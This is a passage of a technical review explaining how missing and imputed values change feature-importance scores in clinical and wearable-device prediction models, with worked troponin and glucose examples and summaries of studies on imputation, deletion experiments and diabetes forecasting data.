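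Von Kleist and colleagues list 12 medical prediction papers from 2022 to 2025 that report importance scores without stating what they assume about the missing values. They also name Vo and colleagues among those who compared both kinds of method without noticing that the two kinds estimate different quantities.

### The two formulas

Both definitions use leave-one-covariate-out, here for an input j:

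full-data importance of j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X*₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X*))]

observed-data importance of j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ, R₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X, R))]

Y is the outcome, L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average over patients. The model f uses every input, and f₋ⱼ uses every input except j. X* stands for the true values of all inputs, including those that nobody measured. X is the record with its blanks, and R is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs have a value. Each formula is the error without input j minus the error with it. The first formula assumes complete data, and the second uses data with the gaps that actually occur.

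The observed-data formula removes the mark Rⱼ together with the value. A model without troponin therefore cannot use whether a patient had the test, which can matter as much as the result.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack, the troponin test is never wrong, and the model has no other inputs. Without troponin, the model's best prediction is a 10% risk for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.09.

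| Whom the hospital tests | Error without troponin | Error with troponin | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (full data) | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| 200 patients picked at random | 0.0900 | 0.0720 | 0.0180 |
| 200 patients who worry the doctors, including 80 with a heart attack | 0.0900 | 0.0195 | 0.0705 |

With random testing, observed-data importance is 20% of full-data importance, the same as the coverage. When doctors choose whom to test, coverage is still 20%, but observed-data importance rises to 78% of full-data importance. Only 20 of the 800 untested patients are having a heart attack, so the model can assign a 2.5% risk to any patient without a result. Knowing who was tested would cut the error by 0.0225 even without the test results.

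Von Kleist and colleagues use simulated patients to show the difference, because the true values behind real gaps are unknown. In their first experiment, three inputs had weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 in the rule that generated the outcome. These inputs were available 75%, 50% and 30% of the time, with gaps at random. Full-data importance rose from the first input to the third, as the weights did. Observed-data importance was flat across the three, because the inputs with larger weights were missing more often.

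In a second experiment the average rates stayed the same, but the third input's true value influenced whether the other two were measured at the next time point. The third input's observed-data importance then fell further, because gaps in the other two columns now carried information about its value and leaving it out did less harm to a model's predictions. In the troponin example, doctors' choices about whether to order the test raised that test's score. Informative missingness can therefore raise or lower an input's score, depending on whether the information lies in that input's own missing values or in those of other inputs.

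Finding no association between how often an input is missing and its permutation importance doesn't show that missing data leave the ranking intact. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases*, published in 2022, found no such association in real records, but the first simulation produced the same result despite a threefold difference in weight. Real hospitals may also run their most informative tests least often, since those tests can be expensive or invasive.

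### Dropping an input and no longer measuring it

The engineer can't conclude from a low observed-data score that doctors should stop ordering the test, because they often use one test to decide whether a patient gets another.

Suppose the hospital tests everyone for troponin and sends exactly those with a positive result for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. A model that runs after both tests predicts equally well if the engineer deletes the troponin column, because whether a patient had an angiogram already shows whether the troponin result was positive. Troponin's observed-data importance is therefore zero. But if the hospital stopped measuring troponin, no patient would qualify for an angiogram, and the model's error would rise from zero to 0.09.

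Von Kleist and colleagues call the second quantity leave-one-covariate-unmeasured. It compares the current error with the error the model would make if input j were always blank and every later decision changed accordingly. The two quantities agree only if measuring j does not affect which other inputs get measured. Estimating the effect of stopping a test requires methods from causal inference, which they leave to others.

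### What full-data importance requires

An analyst can calculate observed-data importance from the available records, using a model that accepts blanks. Full-data importance also depends on the missing values, so the analyst must add assumptions to estimate it.

One assumption is that a recorded value is the true value. A watch that stores a zero for a workout it failed to record violates this assumption. Another assumption is about why values are missing, for example that they are missing at random.

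Positivity is the assumption most likely to fail in medicine. It requires every kind of patient to have some chance of a complete set of measurements, so P(R = all ones | X*, Y) > 0 for every combination of true values and outcome that occurs.

A hospital might never test patients under 40 for troponin. Age is recorded for everyone, so the troponin values are missing at random in the statistical sense, but positivity fails. The records contain no information on how troponin relates to heart attacks in younger patients, and more data from the same hospital wouldn't add any. Software will still fill in the missing results by extending the pattern found in older patients, usually without a warning.

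Repeated measurements make the requirement much harder to meet. Von Kleist and colleagues point out that every patient would then need some chance of getting every test at every time point.

Their third experiment lowered the measurement rates of the three inputs to 40%, 20% and 10% at each of three time points. At these rates, a patient has a 0.8% chance of having all three inputs at one time point, and about a one in two million chance of having them at all three. The test set of 40,000 patients would contain about 57 complete records at the original rates and almost certainly none at the lower rates. Estimates from complete records were acceptable at the original rates but strongly biased at the lower ones, even though positivity still held because no probability was exactly zero.

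### Which methods estimate which quantity

The choice of how to treat blanks usually decides which kind of importance a paper reports, whether or not its authors intended it.

| Treatment of blanks | Full-data importance | Observed-data importance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep complete records only | Yes, if values are missing completely at random | No |
| Weight complete records by 1 ÷ their chance of being complete | Yes, under the assumptions above | No |
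| Multiple imputation that uses the outcome | Yes, under the assumptions above | No |
| Multiple imputation that ignores the outcome | Biased | No |
| Fill with the mean and add a "was missing" variable | No | Yes |
| Native missing-value handling | No | Yes |
| Fill with one best guess from the other inputs | Biased | Biased |

Weighting uses each complete record to represent similar patients whose records have gaps. If a certain kind of patient has a 25% chance of having a complete record, each complete record from that group counts four times. When positivity fails, some kinds of patients have no chance of having a complete record, so no weight can be calculated for them.

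Multiple imputation has to use the outcome to fill in missing values. If the software ignores who had a heart attack when it fills in troponin values, those values carry no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs already provide, and troponin loses importance before anyone calculates a score. But a poor imputation model can put too much information about the outcome into the filled-in values and make the predictions look better than they are. Von Kleist and colleagues say that many analysts leave the outcome out for this reason, and they call omitting it "fundamentally flawed".

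Mean imputation, which statisticians often criticise, is sound for observed-data importance if the model is flexible and is also given the "was missing" variable. The fill value adds no information, and the model can learn how missingness relates to the outcome.

Filling each gap with a single best guess from the other inputs fits neither purpose. Suppose the software estimates missing blood pressures from heart rate. When the analyst removes the heart rate column, part of its information remains in the blood pressure column, so heart rate seems less important than it is. This bias disappears if the filling is part of the model and uses only the inputs that the model is allowed to see. The method also fails for full-data importance. If someone is equally likely to exercise for 0 or 60 minutes, the best guess is 30, but when a model's response is curved, its predicted risk at 30 minutes isn't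 the average of the risks at 0 and 60.

Two other papers measured how filling gaps before calculating importance affects the results. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) covers data from several sites, some of which lack whole groups of inputs. Filling in those inputs first gave Shapley values a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods without imputation. The paper's alternative makes an estimate from complete data and uses the incomplete sites only to reduce its noise, after screening out sites that don't match. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, examined confidence intervals for permutation importance and Shapley values. Filling each gap once understated the uncertainty, and in most cases only multiple imputation gave intervals that contained the true value about as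 often as they should.

Full-data importance also depends on the data used to train the model. Von Kleist and colleagues trained one model on data with many gaps and another on complete data, then scored both on complete data. Full-data importance was lower for the model trained with gaps. A researcher who fills in the test data perfectly can therefore still underestimate an input's importance, because the model never learned to make full use of that input.

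### When measurement habits change

Researchers have begun to use this distinction. In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) present a significance test that replaces an input's value with a typical one and measures how much worse each prediction becomes. The median change is the input's importance score. When testing an input, they drop patients with no value for it and, citing Von Kleist and colleagues, interpret the result as observed-data importance. They add that this may be the more relevant quantity when the same gaps will persist after deployment.

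However, the term refers to different averages in the two papers. Von Kleist and colleagues average over everyone, including patients with a missing value. If the troponin table covered only tested patients, the importance in the row for random testing would be 0.09 instead of 0.018. The larger number measures how useful a result is once a patient has one. The engineer needs the smaller number because the model must also serve untested patients.

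Either form of observed-data importance depends on a hospital's habits as well as its patients, so it applies to deployment only while those habits last. Suppose a shortage of test kits leads the hospital to test every fifth arrival instead of the patients who worry the doctors. The hospital still tests 20% of patients, so a check on the share of missing values would not detect the change. But the old model still gives untested patients a 2.5% risk, and their true risk is now 10%. The model's error rises from 0.0195 to 0.0765. Troponin's importance falls from 0.0705 to 0.0135, or to 0.018 if the engineer retrains the model.

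Full-data importance stays at 0.09 throughout, so it is the better measure to transfer between hospitals, but it is also harder to estimate from hospital records. An engineer who reports observed-data importance should therefore state the testing policy under which it was measured.

### Which input to measure more often

The analyst wants to change the testing policy, so a score tied to the current one is of limited use. For this purpose, Von Kleist and colleagues introduce the feature measurement importance gradient, which estimates how fast the error would fall if the hospital measured an input slightly more often.

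They multiply the odds of measuring input j by a number δ. If 20% of patients get a test, the odds are 0.25, and δ = 1.1 raises them to 0.275, or about 21.6% of patients. The gradient is the rate at which the error falls as δ rises from 1. Let πⱼ be a patient's probability of having j measured, given everything measured before. The gradient then works out as

Gⱼ = E[ πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) × (error if j is left blank − error if j is measured) ]

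The data contain only one of the two errors for each patient, because each patient was either measured or not. The estimate therefore weights the errors that the model actually made. A patient with a measurement contributes −(1 − πⱼ) times their error, and a patient without one contributes +πⱼ times theirs. The average of these contributions has the same expected value as the formula. The analyst doesn't have to fill in missing values and needs only the existing model and a second model, trained on a separate part of the data, that predicts who gets measured.

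In the troponin example, if 200 patients are tested at random, those patients have no error and contribute nothing to the gradient. The other 80% contribute 0.2 × 0.09 each on average, so the gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.0144. Raising the odds of a test by 10% should cut the error by about 0.0014.

The method doesn't require positivity. Where πⱼ is 0 or 1, πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) is zero and the patient contributes nothing to the estimate. This keeps the estimate stable, but if doctors never test patients under 40, the gradient gives no information about them, even if they are the group in which more testing would save the most lives. The gradient can guide small changes to a policy that already varies from patient to patient, but it is little help in deciding whether to extend a test to a new group.

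It also assumes that the decision to measure depends only on earlier recorded information. This assumption fails if a doctor orders troponin because a patient looks grey but doesn't write that down.

The fourth experiment gave three inputs equal weight. The first was never missing, and the second was missing half of the time. The third never changed within a patient. It was available for everyone at the start and missing half of the time after that. The gradient was zero for the first input, which had no gaps to fill, and positive for the second. It was slightly negative for the third, since measuring an unchanging value again adds no information. Yet the third input had high full-data and observed-data importance, so a hospital that used either ranking to plan its testing would have spent money on repeating that measurement.

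All four experiments used artificial data, and Von Kleist and colleagues leave real cases for later work. Their confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because they didn't retrain the model for each resample.

### Rankings that mislead without any blanks

If every patient had every measurement, the two kinds of importance would have the same value, but a biomedical researcher could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

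Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and measured glucose follows

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

where carbohydrate is in grams, diabetes is 1 or 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no connection with who has diabetes. But its Shapley values suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely.

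If breakfasts average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, a glucose reading of 135 alone implies a 37% chance of diabetes. The chance rises to 98% if the patient ate only 40 grams, because so little food can't account for the reading, and falls to 7% if the patient ate 80 grams. Knowing only the size of the breakfast doesn't change the estimated chance of diabetes, so breakfast's Shapley value is half the change it makes when glucose is already known. That is about +31 points for the small breakfast and −15 for the large one.

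The predictions are right, and a good model should use breakfast this way, but it is a mistake to read the score as a fact about breakfast. Statisticians call breakfast a suppressor here, meaning an input that helps by explaining away variation in another input. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and fixing its value creates a link between causes that are otherwise unrelated.

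Martin and Haufe's remedy changes how the other inputs enter the calculation. For a set S of other inputs, they replace the usual change in prediction with

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where do(S) means that someone sets those inputs by hand instead of observing them. If an experimenter set a patient's glucose to 135, breakfast would no longer help to explain the reading, and it would reveal nothing about diabetes. Its score becomes zero. The model's knowledge of breakfast still counts, but as part of the importance of glucose.

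In another simulation, with body mass index, glucose and average blood sugar as inputs, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against type 2 diabetes, and the corrected values reversed the sign. Ordinary Shapley values were also misleading, though less so, in real measurements of eight proteins, where one protein with a slight positive link to the target got mixed or negative values.

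The correction requires a causal diagram, which medical researchers often don't have and generally can't derive from the data alone. It also requires fitting two models for every input and every combination of the others, so it doesn't yet scale to a model with hundreds of inputs. For most medical rankings, it is less useful for correcting scores than as a warning that an input with a negative score may be a suppressor rather than a protective factor.

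#### Inputs that nobody recorded

Many causes of illness have no column in the data, not even one with 20% coverage, and their absence changes the importance scores of the inputs that are recorded. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) calculate how much an input's importance could change if the missing columns were available.

Suppose alcohol affects the risk of a low tonight but the app doesn't ask about it. The true rule then consists of one formula for nights with alcohol and another for nights without, each using only recorded inputs. Neither formula predicts all nights as well as the best single model, but if alcohol doesn't matter too much, both come close. The analyst decides how much extra error to allow and collects every model within that limit into what is called a Rashomon set. If the limit is high enough, the set includes both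 formulas. The range from the lowest to the highest importance of exercise across the set, widened to allow for sampling error and for differences between the two kinds of night, should then contain its true importance.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four datasets about criminal reoffending, student dropout, credit and wine. They split each dataset in two, generated the outcomes in each half with a different decision tree, and hid which half a record came from. The ranges contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. But the tests used the correct values for the allowed error and the difference between groups, which an analyst with real data has to guess.

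In their credit example, the best model was right 71% of the time, and an external risk score was important in every near-best model. Once models that were right 68% of the time were also allowed, the set included one that didn't use the risk score at all, even on the favourable assumption that the hidden variable doesn't otherwise shift importance. An unrecorded variable such as income could therefore make the top-ranked input unnecessary. The method hasn't been tested in medicine, but the same doubt applies to a hospital model that ranks one blood test first and has no record of diet, smoking or income.

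## Experiments that delete data on purpose and recompute the explanation

Researchers can test how missing data changes a model's ranking of inputs by starting with complete data, deleting some values, and comparing the rankings before and after. A hospital can't make this comparison for blood tests it never ran, because it doesn't know what the results would have been.

### How a deletion experiment works

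In these experiments, researchers train a model on complete data and compute its importance scores as a reference. They then delete some of the values, either fill the blanks or leave them for the model to handle, retrain the model, and recompute the scores. The experiments measure how far the missing values move the scores from the full-data reference.

A common measure compares SHAP values patient by patient:

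SHAP error = average of (SHAP value after deletion − SHAP value with complete data)²

If exercise has SHAP values of +6 and −6 on two nights before the deletion and +4 and −4 afterwards, the SHAP error is 4. The ranking may still be the same, because the values for the other inputs may have shrunk too. Capała, Tworek and Sousa (2024), in *Preservation of Feature Stability in Machine Learning under Data Uncertainty*, instead measure the change in an input's overall score and divide it by the input's average score over all levels of deletion. An input that scores 6 with complete data, 4 with half the values deleted, and 5 on average has changed by 40%.

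The results also depend on whether researchers delete values from the training data, which affects what the model learns, or from the test data, which can lower a score even if the model stays the same.

In an early experiment on deaths after heart attacks, cited by Vo and colleagues, both the amount of missing data and the method of filling it affected the importance of the inputs. Another early study, *The Impact of Missing Data Imputation on Model Performance and Explainability* by Baysal Erez, Flokstra and colleagues, compared seven filling methods on three small datasets (150 irises, 106 cases of possible appendicitis and 73 lung samples). The researchers deleted 10%, 50% or 70% of the training values and left the test data complete. The difference in SHAP values grew with the amount deleted in almost every case, so gaps in the training data alone can change how a model explains its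 prediction for a patient with a complete record. When the chance of deletion depended on the values themselves, filling with the mean changed the explanations most.

Later researchers looked more closely at which inputs lose importance, and by how much.

### When the top-ranked input changes

Vo and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest version of this experiment and also ran it on four real datasets: California house prices, diabetes, types of glass and handwritten digits. They deleted between 20% and 80% of the values at random and repeated each experiment ten times. They filled the blanks with six methods, ranging from the mean to a pair of competing neural networks. For house prices and diabetes, they then used a linear model to make predictions from the filled data. They gave the unfilled data to XGBoost, a program for boosted trees that can handle blanks itself.

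With complete California data, the linear model ranked latitude first, ahead of longitude and the area's median income. With 20% of the values deleted, median income ranked first with all seven methods of handling the missing values.

Part of the reason may be the shape of California. The state runs from north-west to south-east, so latitude and longitude have a strong negative correlation, and the effect of one shows up clearly only when the other is known. Random gaps often remove one and leave the other. Suppose the two inputs have the same slope β and a correlation of ρ, a random share c of each column survives, and the analyst fills the blanks with the mean. In a large sample, the slope of each becomes

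β′ = β(1 + ρ) / (1 + cρ)

With a correlation of −0.9 and 20% of the values missing, the slope falls to 36% of its original size. The missing values have SHAP values of zero, which lowers the score to 29% of its original size. An input unrelated to the other two keeps its slope and 80% of its score, so it can rank above both.

Income also ranks first with methods that estimate a missing latitude from the longitude, although these should do less damage than filling in the mean. Vo and colleagues don't explain this ranking.

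As the share of deleted data rose from 20% to 80%, the score of median income fell from about 0.15 to 0.13 with the six filling methods, but rose from 0.33 to 0.69 with XGBoost. The difference between 0.15 and 0.33 can't be attributed to missing data alone, because the reference is a linear model and the experiment has no XGBoost model trained on complete data. Trees can fit curved relationships that a linear model misses, so they might give income a higher score even with complete data. Vo and colleagues conclude that using XGBoost directly on incomplete data can seriously affect explanations, but their comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of changing the model.

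The change of model can't explain the rise from 0.33 to 0.69, because XGBoost made the predictions behind both figures. Much of the rise probably comes from the blanks. At 40% deletion, some blank incomes had SHAP values of about 1.6, and some blank latitudes and longitudes had values of about −1.2. A value deleted at random carries no information about the price of a house, so the SHAP values of blanks should average close to zero. These large values may arise because XGBoost sends all blanks to the same side at each split in a tree, and so treats a missing income like a high one or like a low one.

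XGBoost's prediction error on the California data rose only from 0.223 with 20% of the values deleted to 0.231 with 80% deleted, which is odd because a record in the second case keeps fewer than two of its nine values on average. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the filled-in data went to a linear model or to XGBoost. Both are reasons for some caution about the exact scores.

Results on the diabetes data, the only medical dataset of the four, were closer to what one would expect. XGBoost's prediction error rose from 0.193 to 0.549, and its SHAP error rose from 0.063 to 0.224. With mean imputation, the SHAP error rose from 0.019 to 0.049.

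### Measured and filled-in values in the same model

Comparing groups of records within a single trained model ensures that differences in importance don't come from a change in the model. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, did this with 19 datasets, most of them unrelated to medicine, in which each value had a 20% or 50% chance of deletion. They filled the blanks using the other inputs and trained XGBoost on the result. For the two most important inputs in each dataset, they then computed permutation importance separately for test records where the input was measured and those where it was filled in.

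On average, an input was half as important when its value was filled in, but many inputs were only a tenth as important, and some were as important as before. This is plausible, because a value estimated from the other inputs adds no information beyond what is already in those inputs. A filled-in haemoglobin level may be close to the true value if the red blood cell count is on record, but the record may contain nothing that helps estimate the level of a rare antibody.

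The size of this loss can change a ranking. In the earlier example, 20% of patients had the blood test. It scored 0.2 and ranked below pulse, which scored 0.5, because missing results added nothing to its score. If filled-in results count half as much as real ones, the blood test scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and ranks first. If they count a tenth as much, it scores 0.28 and drops back to second.

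Le Morvan and Varoquaux also tested adding a yes/no variable for each input to record whether its value was missing. This generally improved predictions, even though they had deleted the values at random and the blanks carried no information about the outcome. They suggest that the variable lets the model respond differently to 30 measured minutes of exercise than to 30 minutes that somebody filled in. When they shuffled the yes/no values within each record, which preserved the number of blanks but not their position, the two neural networks they tested predicted worse than without the added variables, and XGBoost did no better or worse.

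A "was missing" variable can be important by the ablation measure even when the value is missing for reasons unrelated to health. So a high score for such a variable in a hospital model is not enough to show that doctors chose whom to test based on risk.

### How uncertain the scores become

Most published importance rankings come without a margin of error, and filling in missing values makes the scores less certain than they look. Golchian and Wright measured this effect in December 2025 by generating 1,000 records from a known rule, deleting 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, and calculating intervals that should contain the true importance 95% of the time. They repeated this 1,000 times in each setting and counted how often the intervals contained the true importance.

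With multiple imputation, the uncertainty of a score has two parts. W is the average variance within each completed dataset, which reflects the limited number of patients. B is the variance between the scores from the different completed datasets, which reflects not knowing the missing values. For m completed datasets, the standard formula for the total is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Suppose W is 0.0004 and B is 0.0006. If an analyst fills each gap once, with a random draw from a good imputation model, then m = 1 and the total variance is 0.0016, which gives a standard error of 0.04. But the analyst can't estimate B from one dataset, and so reports the square root of W, which is 0.02. The interval is half as wide as it should be, and contains the true score about 67% of the time instead of 95%. With 40 completed datasets, the analyst can estimate both W and B, and the standard error is 0.032.

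In the simulations, Golchian and Wright created 10, 20 or 40 completed datasets, with more when more values were missing. Multiple imputation usually gave coverage close to 95%. The version that borrows real values from similar records worked best when the true relationship was a straight line, and the version based on random forests worked best when it was curved. Part of this success was luck, because multiple imputation tended to overstate the variance, the resampling method they used tended to understate it, and the two errors often cancelled out.

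The single-imputation methods usually produced intervals that were too narrow. Among them, random forest imputation came close to the complete-data result when 10% of the values were missing, but did worse as that share grew. Mean imputation did worst for SHAP scores and permutation importance. Its intervals for permutation importance even narrowed as more values were removed, so an analyst would appear more certain with less data.

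An interval can also miss the true value because its centre is wrong. Mean imputation made important inputs look less important than they were. The random-forest method often made them look more important, perhaps because it used the outcome to fill the gaps and fitted the outcome too closely.

### Accurate predictions with a changed explanation

A developer who tries several ways of filling gaps will usually keep the one that predicts best. In the California data of Vo and colleagues, this would often have been a poor way to choose an explanation. Lower numbers are better in every column:

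| Treatment of blanks | Prediction error, 20% deleted | SHAP error, 20% deleted | Prediction error, 80% deleted | SHAP error, 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left blank for XGBoost | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |
| Random forests (missForest) | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| Bell-curve formula (DIMV) | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
| Chained equations (MICE) | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.263 | 0.090 |
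| Mean | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |

At 80% deletion, XGBoost predicted best and had by far the largest SHAP error, although some of that error comes from the change of model. In the fairer comparison between filling methods, mean imputation predicted slightly better than the bell-curve formula, but its SHAP error was almost twice as large.

The two goals don't always conflict. On the handwritten digits, the random-forest method restored the deleted values most accurately and also had the smallest SHAP error at every level of deletion.

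*The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers* (2023) addressed the question more directly. The researchers generated data in which every input was equally important by design, so the SHAP values should have been symmetrical. For each type of model, they picked two versions that predicted well, one trained on data whose missing values had been filled in well and the other on data whose missing values had been filled in badly. According to Vo and colleagues, the badly filled data led to misleading importance scores. Checking each column separately, like checking predictive performance, may not reveal bad filling, because the filled-in values can have the right average and spread in every column while the relationships between the columns are wrong.

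Restoring deleted values accurately doesn't guarantee good predictions. When Baysal Erez and colleagues deleted 70% of the training values from their iris and appendicitis datasets, the method that came closest to the true values led to the least accurate random forest, at 82%, and the method that was furthest off led to the most accurate, at 90%. The datasets were small and there were only five runs, so chance may account for much of the difference. But no single method was best at restoring values, predicting and explaining, and the researchers advise developers to decide in advance which of these they want.

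A drop in accuracy can sometimes alert developers that an explanation is unreliable. Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values from measurements of 1,599 red wines and predicted the wines' quality ratings. The average squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with mean imputation. Mean imputation also drastically understated the importance of alcohol, the top-ranked input, but the order of the inputs stayed much the same. The 17% increase in error with mean imputation is large enough for a careful developer to notice, although Golchian and Wright describe the model's performance as not much affected.

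#### Why accuracy can stay the same

Large losses of data can have little effect on accuracy. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WavesFM*, trained a model on pulse and movement signals from wearable devices to predict 58 self-reported characteristics, such as obesity and the use of particular medicines. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the characteristic than to a random person without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.767 with a full week of data, 0.761 with weekends only, and 0.742 with only the hours from midnight to 6 a.m.

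This is good news for people who wear a watch only some of the time. But a model that receives only night-time data can't use that week's walks, workouts or daytime heart rate, so these inputs now have zero importance and the model must rely more on others. An average over 58 predictions could also hide a large loss for a few of them.

A model's accuracy and the apparent importance of its variables can change by different amounts. Suppose, for example, that daytime and night-time heart rate each have a correlation of 0.7 with an outcome and 0.95 with each other.

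| | Variation explained | Weight of daytime heart rate | Weight of night-time heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recorded | 50.3% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Night only | 49.0% | none | 0.70 |

Accuracy has barely changed, but one input has disappeared from the ranking and the weight of the other has almost doubled. Importance depends on which input the model takes information from, and this can change with little effect on accuracy as long as the inputs together still contain about the same information. The more the inputs overlap, the less one can infer about the explanation from stable accuracy, and signals from a single wrist overlap a great deal.

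Accuracy is an even weaker check on the filled-in values when the model is flexible. Le Morvan and Varoquaux deleted values at random and scored both the filled-in values and the predictions by the share of variation they captured. When the filled-in values improved, the predictions usually improved by at most a tenth as much, and XGBoost's by about a fortieth or less. With 50% of values deleted, switching from mean imputation to their best method raised the score for the filled-in values by about 0.3, but the score for XGBoost's predictions by only about 0.0075. A developer could easily dismiss a difference that small and keep mean imputation, which in the wine data would have hidden much of the importance of alcohol.

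Capała and colleagues propose a model that is less sensitive to missing values. It considers each input separately and skips any that are blank. An input's importance depends on how differently its values are distributed among, for example, patients who recover and patients who don't. Random gaps in one column therefore make its score noisier but can't shift importance to another column. They report that the model's accuracy and its choice of important inputs degraded less than those of standard tree models as more data went missing. However, the model can't learn combinations, such as exercise being riskier after a light dinner. An earlier version also made noticeably worse predictions than standard methods when the data were complete or nearly so.

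### Gaps that random deletion doesn't reproduce

Le Morvan and Varoquaux point out that random deletion is the easiest case for filling methods, because whether a value is missing depends on nothing else. If an explanation changes even then, there is little reason to trust it with real gaps. Real gaps are often longer, affect several inputs at once and carry information about the patient, so an explanation that stays the same under random deletion may still be unreliable with real gaps.

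#### Signals that fail together

*Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* (Goodman, Nzoyem and colleagues, 2026) studied nine signals from a smartwatch worn by one person with epilepsy. Two of them, heart rate and the time between heartbeats, have a correlation of −0.99, so each is an almost perfect substitute for the other. But the watch derives both from the same light sensor, so whenever heart rate was missing, the time between beats was missing too.

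If researchers independently delete a random 20% of the heart rate values and 20% of the values for time between beats, both are missing only 4% of the time. If both signals come from one sensor that fails 20% of the time, both are missing 20% of the time. A random-deletion experiment would therefore suggest that the time between beats can replace heart rate when it is missing, and that the two together lose little importance. When the shared sensor fails, the model has to use something else, such as the time of day. Even the step count may be unavailable, because nearly all the other signals disappeared when the movement sensor failed.

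Real gaps can also be long. The quarter of heart-rate gaps that lasted more than about an hour contained 79% of the missing minutes. During the shorter half of the gaps, an average of 3.8 of the other eight signals were still available, compared with 2.1 during the longest quarter. The typical error of the best filling method rose from 0.37 to 0.48 standard deviations.

Goodman and colleagues then copied the pattern of real gaps from one part of the recording and imposed it on another, so that signals disappeared together and for realistic lengths of time. Training a gap-filling neural network on these patterns cut its error in the longest gaps by 43%. Methods that perform best under random deletion may therefore not perform best on data from a watch.

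Even the improved method rarely produced heart rates as high as the highest real ones, although unusually high rates may precede a seizure. A prediction model trained on such data might therefore give heart rate too little importance. Goodman and colleagues couldn't test this because the participant had recorded seizures only in a weekly diary. The study had only one participant, so the exact figures may not apply to other people or devices.

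#### Blanks that carry information

Random deletion also removes any link between a missing value and the patient's health, and in hospitals this link is often strong. In the troponin example, the test kept 78% of its full-data importance when doctors chose whom to test, but only 20% when patients were chosen at random. A random-deletion experiment would reproduce only the lower figure, making the test look far less useful to the hospital's model than it is.

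Some researchers make the chance of deleting a value depend on the value itself. Le Morvan and Varoquaux repeated their accuracy experiments with higher values more likely to be deleted, using a smooth formula. Better filling then helped even less. For XGBoost without "was missing" variables, it made predictions slightly worse on average, probably because a realistic estimate is harder to recognise as a filled-in value than the mean is. Such tests are still uncommon. *Evaluating the Cyclical Hybrid Imputation Technique (CHIT) under MCAR, MAR, and MNAR*, published in 2026, notes that surprisingly few studies compare filling methods under all three missing-data mechanisms. A smooth formula is also only a crude approximation of a doctor's decision about whether to order a test, which may depend on the patient's appearance, the cost of the test and how busy the ward is.

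Starting from complete records creates a further problem, because the patients who have them can be very different from the rest. In *Mission imputable*, Saha Roy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,337 hospital patients with COVID-19, of whom only 317 had a result for every selected test. Of those 317, 89% went to intensive care, compared with 32% of all 3,337. A deletion experiment on the 317 would have a clear reference ranking, but only for an unusually sick group.

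#### Missing events that don't look missing

All these experiments mark the deleted values as missing, so the software can identify which cells to fill. A watch that fails to detect a workout stores a zero instead of a missing value. To imitate this, researchers would have to replace some of the recorded workouts with zeros, leave the changes unmarked and recompute the importance of exercise. They would also need a dataset whose original workout record they could trust to be nearly complete, such as one from a supervised exercise programme.

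## Glucose forecasting with typed-in meals and automatic device records

Type 1 diabetes data contain real examples of missed events that look like zeros. Glucose monitors and insulin pumps record data automatically, but patients have to type in their meals. The disease is also a good test case because carbohydrate is known to raise blood glucose and insulin to lower it. A low importance score for meals must therefore come from the records, the model or the forecasting task.

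Many of the models below forecast the glucose level itself, usually 30 or 60 minutes ahead. Their error is measured in mg/dL as the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and measured glucose.

### How a forgotten lunch becomes a zero

*MetaboNet* (Wolff, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) combines 21 datasets covering 3,135 people with type 1 diabetes. All records are on a five-minute grid, so a full day has 288 rows per person. The insulin column gives the total delivered in each five-minute interval, while the carbohydrate column is positive only in the few rows where the patient logged food. Wolff and colleagues warn that in both columns a zero may stand for a missing value and a blank may mean there was nothing to record.

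*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting models on the public part of this collection. It filled blanks with zeros for up to 12 hours after a carbohydrate entry but for only one hour after an insulin entry, then discarded rows that still lacked a value.

Suppose someone logs breakfast at 8 a.m. and dinner at 7 p.m. but forgets to log lunch. If the source left the hours between entries blank, every row between the two meals is filled with a zero, and the model is trained on an afternoon in which glucose seems to rise without food. The carbohydrate column has a value in every row, but nobody knows what share of meals was logged. A gap in the insulin record is treated as "no insulin" for an hour at most, so the filling rule itself may make insulin appear more important than carbohydrates.

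The choice of participants can also affect how important insulin appears. Jeffries and colleagues excluded four datasets that lacked carbohydrate values between meals, as well as people who inject insulin. In the nine remaining datasets, 845 of the 1,217 pump users came from a study of Loop, an open-source system that adjusts insulin delivery automatically. When an unlogged lunch raises glucose, such a system can deliver more insulin. The insulin data then reflect a meal that is missing from the carbohydrate data, so some of insulin's apparent importance may come from information about food.

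Logged meals also provide some of the same information as insulin doses. A patient who needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate takes six units for a 60-gram dinner, so a model can often estimate the carbohydrate in the dinner from the dose.

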